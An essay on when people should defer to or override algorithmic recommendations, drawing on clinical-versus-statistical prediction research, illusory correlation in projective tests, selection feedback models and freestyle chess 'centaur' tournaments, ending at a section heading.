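# Deferring to Algorithms Where There Is No Clear Objective or Feedback, and What Competition Changes

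## The question, the two arguments and the arithmetic of overriding

Deferring to an algorithm means adopting its recommendation even when one's own judgement differs, and overriding it means deciding against the recommendation. The algorithm may be any fixed or learned procedure that turns information into a recommendation, from a two-line formula to a large language model. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence on this choice back to parole studies of the 1920s, before there were computers. In a parole case, an interviewer might meet a prisoner, read his file and become convinced that he will keep out of trouble, while a formula that uses only his type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules classes him as likely to fail on parole. The parole board must then choose which judgement to follow.

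Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report a comparison of the two methods in Pennsylvania, where the parole board followed interviewers' advice in all but one of 743 final decisions in 1977 and 1978. About a quarter of the people it released failed within a year, by the board's own count. The interviewers' ratings bore almost no relation to who failed, with a highest correlation of .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The three-fact formula reached .22. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation, but the interviewers had the same sort of background facts and predicted failure less well. They did somewhat better at predicting how serious a new offence would be, with a correlation of .27, but past heroin use, recorded simply as yes or no, reached .45.

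This comparison is possible only because the board had an objective and researchers collected feedback. An objective is a stated standard for judging which outcomes are better. Feedback is information about how a decision turned out, and it can correct the next decision if it reaches the person who makes it. Algorithms now give advice in many open-ended domains, where the objective is vague or disputed, or where feedback is missing, late or ambiguous.

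Three different problems are easily confused here. The first is that the outcome sometimes arrives late. An admissions committee finds out how its students did years afterwards, when the applicants and half the committee have changed. The second is selective feedback, where the outcome is seen only for some choices. The Pennsylvania board granted parole in 84.7% of its cases and could follow those people, but nobody will ever see how the others would have behaved if released. The third is that sometimes no fact would settle which choice was better. If a woman gives up a post abroad to look after her father, reasonable people with a complete record of both possible lives could still disagree about which one she should have led.

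The remedies also differ. When feedback is late, people can keep good records and wait. When it is selective, they can experiment. For instance, an employer can hire a few applicants it would normally reject and see how they do. When no fact would settle the choice, more data doesn't help until somebody picks a standard, which is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Even the parole board used a proxy, since it counted both new crimes and technical violations of the terms of release as "failures".

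### Meehl and the broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions. He called it clinical prediction when an expert weighs the facts mentally, and statistical prediction when a formula does. For a fair comparison, both had to use the same facts, and the formula had to be tested on new cases. Meehl found about 20 comparisons, covering outcomes such as academic results, recovery after electroshock therapy and parole violation. According to *Don't Touch the Computer*, an essay in Behavioral Scientist, the formula matched or beat the expert in all but one.

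Later reviews covered many more studies and found much the same. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians in 63, equally accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8. The pattern held regardless of the clinicians' experience, and they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Because nearly half of the comparisons were ties, the formula is best described as "equal or better", and a tie still favours it where it costs less.

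Part of the explanation is noise. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that imitated how that clinician weighted the test's 11 scales, then compared their accuracy on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge beyond the clinician's own, but it applied the same weights every time, which the clinician did not.

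Recht points out that Meehl's problems require a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Predicting a parole violation meets both conditions, but judging whether a line of research is promising meets neither, at least until somebody turns it into a score. There is also disagreement about the kind of problem Meehl studied. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* sets out the view of forensic psychologists who assess the risk of violence with a list of validated risk factors and then use their discretion. They hold that discretion guided by such a list is as accurate as a formula and more useful for managing the risk.

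Meehl also allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but you then learn that the person is in hospital with a broken leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so you should ignore the 90%. The exception applies only when the fact is missing from the formula and strong enough to decide the case more or less alone.

People think they have found such facts far more often than the facts occur. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment with a rule for guessing which of two baseball players had won an award. The rule, which is to pick the player whose team finished higher, is right 70% of the time. Always following it would have given 14 correct answers. Participants who knew baseball and those who did not both averaged fewer than 14, and those who knew baseball did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. An earlier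 experiment with psychiatric diagnosis gave the same result. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tried this arrangement, a formula plus an expert free to improve on it, in only a few settings.

Robyn Dawes also tried something sly on an admissions committee at Oregon. The committee believed that it would see only applicants above a cut-off on grades and test scores. Dawes quietly passed on others who fell below it but seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of them got a rating high enough to have a chance, because for each there was somebody above the cut-off with a comparable strength. An unusual fact may be quite real, then, and still not be a broken leg. (The test shows only that the cut-off agreed with the committee. It cannot show that either was right about who would make a good psychologist.)

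Experts do often have useful information. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and added an overall rating of severity. The overall rating was nearly useless for predicting how long patients lived, while a formula that combined the nine ratings had modest success. The pathologists had noticed relevant features but weighed them badly. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, conclude more generally that clinicians can supply information a formula lacks, and that this information is most useful as an input to the formula. This works for clues that recur often, but a broken leg is too rare for anyone to estimate its weight, so somebody still has to decide when to override the formula.

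### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposing views of intuition before their joint article. Kahneman had spent his career studying its errors, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions fast. They agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Both conditions held for nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not say how. Practice and talent cannot produce the same skill in someone who picks individual stocks, because any publicly available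 cue to a stock's future would already be reflected in its price.

The conditions apply task by task. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven expertise is the rule in professional life, and it is hard to notice in oneself because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value, but his feeling of understanding each candidate did not weaken. So feedback can fail to correct people, particularly when it comes as a summary table long after the interview.

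Robin Hogarth, another psychologist of judgement, divided the environments in which people learn into kind ones, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and connects each outcome to the judgement it bears on, and wicked ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or absent. The standard example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for detecting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined each patient's tongue with his fingers and predicted typhoid. He was always right because he carried the disease from one mouth to the next, so his feedback was plentiful but misleading.

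Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person then applies the lesson to. The environment is kind if the two sets match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires only people with test scores above 10 never sees how the rest would have worked out. If those hired also get excellent mentors, their later success will make both the test and the manager's judgement look better than they are. A larger sample may not help, since every new case is selected in the same way.

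This scheme assumes that each case has a true answer, which the manager could in principle discover. An environment can be wicked even when the objective is clear. When no fact would settle the choice, the problem is more fundamental than a wicked environment.

### The two arguments

According to the mirror argument, a person who gets no feedback sees mainly their own preconceptions in a case, as clinical psychologists once saw the signs they expected to find in patients' drawings. The argument has the following premises.

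1. Intuition becomes skilled only where the environment is regular and feedback corrects the judge. (Empirical.)
2. In open-ended domains such feedback does not reach the judge. (Empirical, and it varies from field to field.)
3. Judgement that feedback has never corrected reflects what the judge already believed or preferred. (Empirical.)
4. The algorithm's recommendations are better than those that such a judge would put in their place. (Empirical, but only where there is a standard to measure "better" by.)
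5. People should follow the better of two sources of decisions. (A norm.)

It follows that people should defer in open-ended domains, since an override adds only prejudice.

There is good evidence for the claim about skill, but the claim that uncorrected judgement is nothing but prejudice goes further than the evidence does. A manager may carry over real skill from a neighbouring task, or may know a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, such as the broken leg. The argument depends most on the algorithm being better, and the lack of feedback also makes a good algorithm harder to build. Kahneman and Klein list the conditions for building an algorithm that can replace judgement: confidence in the list of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and enough stability that the algorithm does not go out of date. An open-ended domain is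 short of these conditions. A formula fitted to a proxy, or to the past verdicts of the same uncorrected judges, may also reflect prejudice, although more consistently. Goldberg's experiment suggests that consistency is worth having even so, but Goldberg had independent diagnoses to check the answers against.

The competition argument starts from rivalry, and its usual example is the economist Tyler Cowen's account of chess teams made up of people and programs.

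1. Competitors differ in when they defer and when they override. (Empirical.)
2. Those who choose their overrides well get better results. (Arithmetic, wherever somebody can score the results.)
3. Competition rewards better results, and does so clearly enough for skill to stand out from luck. (Empirical.)
4. Others copy the winners, or the losers drop out, so good habits of overriding spread. (Empirical.)
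5. What competition rewards is what the decision ought to achieve. (Partly a value judgement.)

On this view, nobody needs a general rule for how much to defer, because people who defer too much or too little will lose to those who defer the right amount.

Competition is a form of feedback here, so it can be kind or wicked like any other. Hogarth and colleagues list survivorship bias among the wicked cases, because failed entrepreneurs disappear from view and anyone who studies the remaining ones will overestimate the chance of success. Survivorship bias can also make the survivors' habits look better than they are. If bold overriding ruins nine founders and enriches the tenth, people will mostly hear from the tenth and may conclude that overriding works. Kahneman and Klein add that in unpredictable fields some people succeed by chance and then suffer from an illusion of skill, and they name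 finance as a rich source of examples. This doesn't refute the competition argument, but its premise about luck needs checking in each field.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose 1,000 cases call for a yes or a no. The algorithm is right in 80% of them and the person in 70%, and they disagree in 300. In a yes/no task exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The algorithm has 100 more correct answers overall, and all of that lead must come from the disagreements, so it is right in 200 of them and the person in 100. (In the other 700 cases they agree, 600 times correctly and 100 times not.)

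*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies a related problem, when to replace an answer that won a majority vote, and gives the bookkeeping in general form. A rescue is an override that turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression is the reverse. The change in accuracy is:

(rescues − regressions) / number of cases

If the person overrides the algorithm in 60 of the 300 disagreements, picked at random, one third of the overrides will be right on average, giving 20 rescues and 40 regressions. Accuracy then falls by 20 cases in 1,000, to 78%. If 36 of the 60 overrides are right, accuracy rises by 12 cases in 1,000, to 81.2%.

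| Which overrides | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 60 at random | 20 | 40 | 78% |
| 60, of which 36 are right | 36 | 24 | 81.2% |
| All 300 disagreements | 100 | 200 | 70% |
| Only the 100 where the person is right | 100 | 0 | 90% |

In a yes/no task, overriding an algorithm improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, overriding a random selection of the cases where they disagree will, on average, fall short of that. If the algorithm is more accurate by g and the two disagree in a share d of all cases, the person is right in a fraction ½(1 − g/d) of the disagreements, which is below one half whenever g is above zero. With a gap of 10 percentage points and disagreement in 30% of cases, the person is right in one third of the disagreements.

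The person therefore needs some signal, such as a hunch or a stray fact, that helps distinguish the disagreements where they are right from those where the algorithm is. If the algorithm is right in two out of three disagreements, the signal must be more than twice as likely to appear when the person is right as when the algorithm is. In the successful example, it appears in 36 of the 100 disagreements where the person is right (36%) and 24 of the 200 where the algorithm is right (12%). A true broken leg easily meets this standard, but a general sense that the case is special probably doesn't.

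There is some evidence on how well people choose which recommendations to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention was most needed. The paper also reviews earlier evidence of both algorithm aversion, where people mark an algorithm down after seeing it err even though it still outperforms the human alternative, and algorithm appreciation, where lay people give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and finds that people seldom change their minds when correct AI advice contradicts them. Results were better when a person and the AI decided separately and a second person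 was called in if they disagreed, so that the person whose judgement was in dispute did not choose whether to override the AI. In the cases where the AI was right, this procedure was correct 10.4 percentage points more often than people who had the AI as an adviser.

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measure these with objective metrics, 20 of which used novices. Every such metric requires a known correct answer. There is none for the woman with the post abroad, so the table above can't be filled in for her case.

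Even when the right answers become known, learning which overrides to make takes many scored cases. Someone whose overrides are right exactly half the time, and so add nothing, will still get 36 or more out of 60 right about 8% of the time by luck. With only ten overrides, the chance of getting six or more right is about 38%. Selective feedback makes learning harder. A parole officer who overrides a formula to release someone will find out how it went, but an officer who overrides it to keep someone in prison will never see what that person would have done if released.

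The same arithmetic limits what competition can show about who overrides well. If 1,000 people each make ten overrides at random from disagreements like those above, about 77 of them will get six or more right and will look skilled. If those 77 each make another ten, only about 6 will get six or more right again. A chess player goes through many such rounds in a year, with a clear result each time, while a company founder gets a handful in a career.

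## Psychologists who read drawings and inkblots

The best evidence for the mirror argument comes from clinical psychologists who used projective tests, in which a patient responds to something ambiguous and the psychologist infers the patient's personality from the response. In the Rorschach test, the patient says what he sees in a series of inkblots. In the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, he draws a person on a blank sheet of paper. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, cite a survey in which these were the two most widely used psychological tests of any kind. They suggest that the tests may be projective in a second way, with the clinician projecting his own preconceptions onto the patient.

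### Signs that were not there

In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman asked 44 clinicians which features of a drawing go with which symptoms. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, report that 91% of the clinicians took atypical eyes as a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% took a large or emphasised head as a sign of intelligence. Manuals for the drawing test listed the same kinds of signs, although many earlier studies had failed to find these relations.

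The Chapmans then showed drawings to undergraduates. Each drawing came with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had linked to drawings. The Chapmans paired statements with drawings at random and balanced the set so that no feature appeared with one symptom more often than with another. Asked which features went with which symptoms, the students reported the same relations as the clinicians, including atypical eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worry about manliness. In other versions, the Chapmans made the true relation the opposite of the one students expected, and students still reported the expected one.

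A second study, in 1969, examined the use of the Rorschach test to identify homosexuality, which American psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. An overwhelming majority of clinicians said that certain responses, such as seeing feminine clothing in a blot, were signs of it. Students picked out the same signs when shown responses and personality statements that were uncorrelated. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) used the same design with handwriting samples and invented personality profiles, and people again saw relations between the two, although they were paired at random.

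The likely explanation is that the sign and the symptom are close in meaning. People associate eyes with suspicion, because suspicious people watch others, and the head with intelligence. Training may strengthen such associations. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham with the MMPI, a long questionnaire that scores patients on ten clinical scales. Dowling and Graham paired the names of the scales with statements about behaviour so that no statement appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates reported a relation for six statements out of ten, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire did so for nine.

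The graduate students reported relations that the set of examples did not contain, although the experimenters had asked about that set. One could defend the students, since a high score on a depression scale probably does go with feeling sad, and somebody who knows this might reasonably give little weight to a small, rigged set. That defence is weaker for the drawing signs, because research on real patients had not found those relations either.

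These experiments concern particular signs, so they don't prove that every use of inkblots is worthless. Emory University quotes Irving Weiner, president of the International Rorschach Society, as saying that competent professionals around the world use the test to detect schizophrenia and depression, and that plenty of published research supports it. Even if he is right, clinicians could not have learned which signs to trust from their impression that a sign kept turning up.

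### Why practice did not cure the error

Rorschach specialists usually trained for at least three semesters, during which they gave, scored and interpreted at least 100 tests under an expert's close supervision (Jensen, 1965). Yet Jensen found no significant difference in validity between beginners and acknowledged masters.

One lies in how people read the evidence in front of them. Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients, of whom 20 are suspicious and 30 draw odd eyes, and that the two have nothing to do with each other. The patients then divide as follows:

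| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Odd eyes | 6 | 24 |
| Ordinary eyes | 14 | 56 |

Suspicious patients make up 20% of both rows, so the eyes don't help predict suspiciousness. To notice this, the clinician has to compare all four numbers. Watts and colleagues report that people attend mainly to the top left cell, where both things happened, because these cases are memorable and fit what they expect. The six cases in that cell feel like evidence, and the clinician will see about six more in every further hundred patients.

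Larrick and Feiler point out that a clinical psychologist may also never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition. More details about a patient don't make up for this. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people successive parts of a case study. As they read more, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew.

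Even when outcomes do arrive, they can reward poor judgement. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth built a model to explain why people remain so confident in judgements that are often wrong. It applies when somebody judges people in order to choose among them and later sees how the chosen ones do. The success rate that this person sees depends on four things:

- the validity of the judgement, meaning how well it separates those who would succeed from those who would not;
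- the base rate, the share of all candidates who would succeed anyway;
- the selection ratio, the share of candidates chosen;
- the treatment effect, the difference that being chosen makes to a person's success.

Suppose a selector fills 200 places at random from 1,000 applicants, 70% of whom would succeed without special help. Being selected brings good teaching or extra attention, and this treatment raises the chance of success to 80%. At the 70% base rate, 140 of the 200 people chosen would have succeeded anyway, and the treatment adds another 20. The selector sees 160 successes out of 200 and wrongly concludes that the selection was skilful, although the selector's judgement produced none of them.

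About 560 of the 800 rejected applicants would also have succeeded without help. That is 70%, the same rate as among those selected, which would show that the selection had no validity. But the selector never sees what happens to the rejected applicants, so they see another 80% success rate with the next year's intake and grow more confident. A worse-than-random selector, whose picks would have succeeded only 62% of the time without help, would still see a 72% success rate if the treatment added the same 10 points.

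If a selector's judgement has some validity, the success rate also depends on the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants accepted. A selector who takes only the top few of many applicants will see a higher success rate than an equally skilled one who has to accept most of them, and may mistake the difference for greater skill.

Competition between selectors would not necessarily correct this. Suppose a rival school selects its students well, so that 78% of them would have succeeded anyway, but teaches them nothing. It will report a 78% success rate and lose to the school that picks at random and reports 80%. Here competition rewards good teaching, which may be desirable, but it doesn't help anyone learn how to select.

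Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a busy waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The better service brings better tips, which seem to prove him right. To test his judgement, he would have to give some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service, which might lose him money. Similarly, a clinician who sees suspicion in a drawing could question the patient warily, receive wary answers, and take them as confirmation.

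The selector lacks half the evidence, whereas the Chapmans' students had all of it and misread it. Hogarth and colleagues likewise distinguish illusory correlations caused by filtered observations from those caused by prior beliefs. An experiment on the rejected applicants would supply the selector's missing evidence, but showing the students more drawings would probably not have corrected their misreading.

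Later experiments suggest that people can also fail to learn from complete feedback. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a simple problem that required revising a probability using new information. Most began by neglecting the base rate. After 200 rounds of feedback, their beliefs remained less accurate than those of a control group whose version of the task left no room for that mistake but offered similar chances to learn. The researchers link the difference to people who began with the wrong idea and then paid only partial attention to the feedback.

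*Expertise*, a set of course notes on decision making, reports a similar failure among 72 business students who bid for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. Only five learned to make the best bid, which was zero, even though the students saw the result of every offer and usually watched their balance fall.

### The reply from people who study experts at work

Gary Klein's school, known as naturalistic decision making, studies how experts decide in the field. In one of Klein's cases, which *Expertise* quotes, a fire lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected. He felt uneasy without knowing why and ordered everyone out, and then the floor where they had been standing collapsed into a fire below. (One such story cannot show how often these feelings are right, because nobody tells stories about retreats from floors that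 held.)

The school replies to the Chapmans that the firefighters had learned from valid cues and quick feedback, which Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition, while the readers of drawings had neither. The readers' failure is therefore weak evidence about the firefighters. This is a good answer, but in giving it the school also accepts the mirror argument's claim about skill in fields without those conditions.

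A further objection is that experiments may take away information experts use. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not they also saw the photograph. So researchers who give an expert and a formula the same coded facts may be underrating the expert. The objection applies less to the drawings, because the clinicians the Chapmans questioned were describing signs they believed in from their own practice, where they saw the whole patient.

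Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed the methods of experimental research on biases and found that it had largely removed learning from its tasks, which would make people look less capable than they are. This objection applies to the Chapmans' experiment, in which students saw the drawings only briefly. It applies less to the experiment with 200 rounds of feedback, though 200 rounds in a laboratory still provide far less experience than a career.

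Experts can also learn from other people's cases. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students begin with treatments tested in thousands of past studies and only then practise on patients. So a judge may be skilled without much personal feedback if the profession has collected feedback and passes it on. Psychologists had collected a good deal of feedback on projective tests, most of it unfavourable, but Jensen notes that most traditional Rorschach courses made little or no reference to the research. The mirror argument applies most strongly where feedback reaches neither the judge nor the judge's teachers.

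### What a formula can be when there are no outcomes

The other half of the mirror argument is that the algorithm would do better. Researchers usually build one by fitting it to known outcomes. If nobody has recorded outcomes, they can copy the judges, combine cues that people have chosen, or fit it to a proxy. A model trained on experts' past verdicts also copies the judges, however many variables it uses.

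Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed copying for this situation. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who records each caller's sex, past attempts and access to a weapon, but only occasionally finds out which callers later died. The psychologist has presumably learned something, but boredom and fatigue make the judgements vary, and a copy would remove that variation.

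For his experiment with 29 clinicians and the MMPI, Goldberg already had the diagnoses of all 861 patients. The typical clinician's judgements correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated .31. The copy was more accurate than the clinician it was based on for 86% of the clinicians. When copies were built from only a tenth of the cases and tested on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

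The mathematics shows where the gain comes from. Goldberg used these four quantities:

- R_e is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the test scores (.46);
- R_s is the correlation between a clinician's judgements and the weighted sum that best imitates them (.77);
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums (.68);
- C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and of the judgements that the weighted sums leave unexplained (.08).

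The accuracy of the copy and of the clinician are then:

copy = G × R_e

clinician = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

With the typical values, the copy scores .68 × .46, or .31. The clinician's first term is about .24, because departures from the usual weights lower it by about .07. The second term adds a little under .05, because some of those departures reflected insight into patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. The copy removes both the errors and the insight, and in this task the errors had a larger effect on the score.

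All of this depends on G, which measures whether the clinician's usual weights predict the truth. Suppose, for simplicity, that a clinician's judgements are a fixed policy plus random error, and that they correlate .8 with the policy. If the policy correlates .40 with the truth, the clinician scores .32 and a copy of the policy scores .40. If the policy is unrelated to the truth, both score zero. If the policy is backwards, with a correlation of −.20, the clinician scores −.16 and the copy does worse, at −.20, because it applies the policy more consistently.

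A formula that copied the clinicians who read drawings would have called a patient suspicious whenever the drawing had odd eyes. Odd eyes were unrelated to suspiciousness, so the formula would have been as uninformative as the clinicians. It would have been better to ignore the eyes and go by how common suspiciousness was among such patients, since neither deferring to the formula nor overriding it with a clinician's impression would have helped. Goldberg assumed that copies would also outperform the judges where no outcomes exist. That assumption needs the most care, because without outcomes nobody can check that the judges have any validity to preserve. He quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the information, the copy will weight it badly too.

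Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that the judges' weights were hardly needed. He and Bernard Corrigan put the variables that judges had used on a common scale and gave them random weights, fixing only the direction, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They made 10,000 such formulas for each task and also tried weighting every variable equally. The table shows average correlations with the outcome in four of the tasks.

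| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by teachers at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

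Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, which suggests that copying did not distil any special wisdom in how the experts weighed the facts. It worked because the experts had chosen useful variables and knew which way each one pointed. Equal weights beat the copies in every row, and in three rows they beat even the weights fitted to outcomes, which are unstable when there are few cases for each variable. (The judges' score in the last row rests on only 23 students.)

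The exact weights matter little as long as the directions are right. If two unrelated variables are on the same scale, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second has a correlation of .80 with a formula that reverses those weights. Dawes therefore recommended formulas with inexact weights for cases without a measurable outcome. An admissions committee may hope to select people who will have fulfilling careers, but it has no precise definition of that and would have to wait at least 20 years to assess it. It can still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation.

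But somebody still has to decide whether each variable raises or lowers the prediction. The Chapmans' clinicians would have entered oddly drawn eyes as a sign of suspiciousness, and equal weighting would have kept the error. Every task in Dawes's table had known outcomes, and the judges did better than chance in all of them. The table shows that simple formulas work when people choose good variables, but it cannot show that people choose good variables where nobody has ever checked.

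Such formulas can also help when people disagree about the objective. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered to them, and they settled on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally and found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use. The city council and the other parties accepted it. The formula helped because people had separated the dispute about values from the facts about bullets, which the experts could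 test.

### Prejudice, stereotype or noise

The mirror argument, that uncorrected judgement reflects the judge's prejudices, combines three kinds of error. Noise is random variation in one person's judgements of the same case. A personal prejudice is a stable leaning peculiar to one judge, and a shared stereotype is one that most judges share.

There is evidence for all of them. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* reports that when pathologists rated the same biopsy twice, their two ratings had a correlation of only .63. For personal leanings, Watts and colleagues describe an experiment in which women saw slides of snakes or spiders and of flowers and mushrooms, followed equally often by a tone, a shock or nothing. Women who were very afraid of the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed those slides, more than women with little fear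 did. The Chapmans' results look more like a stereotype, since the clinicians agreed with one another and untrained students came up with the same signs.

The distinction matters because different remedies work on each:

| Source of error | Copying one judge | Averaging many judges | Fitting a formula to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Removes it | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| Personal prejudice | Keeps it | Mostly removes it | Can remove it |
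| Shared stereotype | Keeps it | Keeps it | Can remove it |

Goldberg's figures allow a rough estimate of their sizes. The typical clinician scored .28, and the best weighted sum of the same test scores reached .46, a gap of .18. Replacing the clinician with a copy closes .03 of the gap by removing noise, less the insight that the copy loses. Averaging the copies of all 29 clinicians brings the score to .33 and closes another .02 by cancelling their individual differences. The remaining .13 comes from weights that the clinicians got wrong on average, as a group. (Averaging the clinicians' own judgements does slightly better, at .35, because it also keeps some of their insight.)

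So in this task, the clinicians shared most of the avoidable error. They may have learned the same mistaken weights from the same training and textbooks, which need not be prejudice in the everyday sense. Ganzach (2000) reanalysed the data and suggests that the clinicians tended to look for confirmation of severe illness more than of mild illness. These numbers come from one questionnaire on which the clinicians had some skill, and the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

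If clinicians mostly share the same error, a second opinion gives less protection than it seems to. A patient whose drawing had odd eyes could have consulted several clinicians and heard the same thing from nearly all of them. A formula copied from clinicians would not be an independent check on any one of them either, but it would put their shared belief in writing, where a researcher could test it against new cases more easily than an unspoken impression.

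Goldberg also tried to find the best judge without using the diagnoses. Copies of clinicians who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group's average. Copies of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse, and he couldn't tell which without the diagnoses.

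## Chess players who work with engines

Chess players learn the result at the end of every game, whereas a clinician who misreads a drawing may never find out. The competition argument draws on teams that played freestyle chess, in which a team may use any help it likes, including other people, databases and chess programs (called engines). A team of people and engines is called a centaur. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while he was world champion, started this kind of play. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes the aim as combining human and machine to produce the highest level of chess ever played.

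### The tournaments of 2005 to 2008

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Each side usually had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus a few seconds per move. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three ordinary computers and four engines. In the final they beat a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600, who also had computers.

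Cramton's own rating was 1685 and Stephen's was 1398. Chess ratings follow the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. With a lead of 900, the weaker player should score about one point in every 180 games, so without engines the amateurs would have had practically no chance. (Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them. He denied it, and joked that the rules would probably have allowed help from the devil.)

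Engines playing alone did badly in the 2005 PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament. Two Hydra machines, with special chess hardware and up to 32 processors, were eliminated early. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker machine completely outclassed the last engine still playing without human help. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process will beat both a powerful machine alone and a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. He repeated this in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017).

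Later tournaments fit this lesson less well. The team that ran Hydra won the second one. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that by the sixth, in June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants were letting an engine play automatically. One of these entrants, running the engine Rybka on 32 processors, came first in the main event, which decided who would play in the final. No grandmaster qualified. Five of the ten finalists were engines playing alone, and one of the other five had time to take part in only two of his own games. Unaided engines made up about half of the field and took half of the places in the final, so human help gave no visible advantage in qualifying, though ten places are too few to rule out a modest one.

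The champions of 2005 came 54th that year, with four points from eight games. But Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name, so the first win was probably not pure luck. Still, eight games is a small sample, and the first tournament alone was not enough to support confident conclusions.

### Choosing which engine to believe

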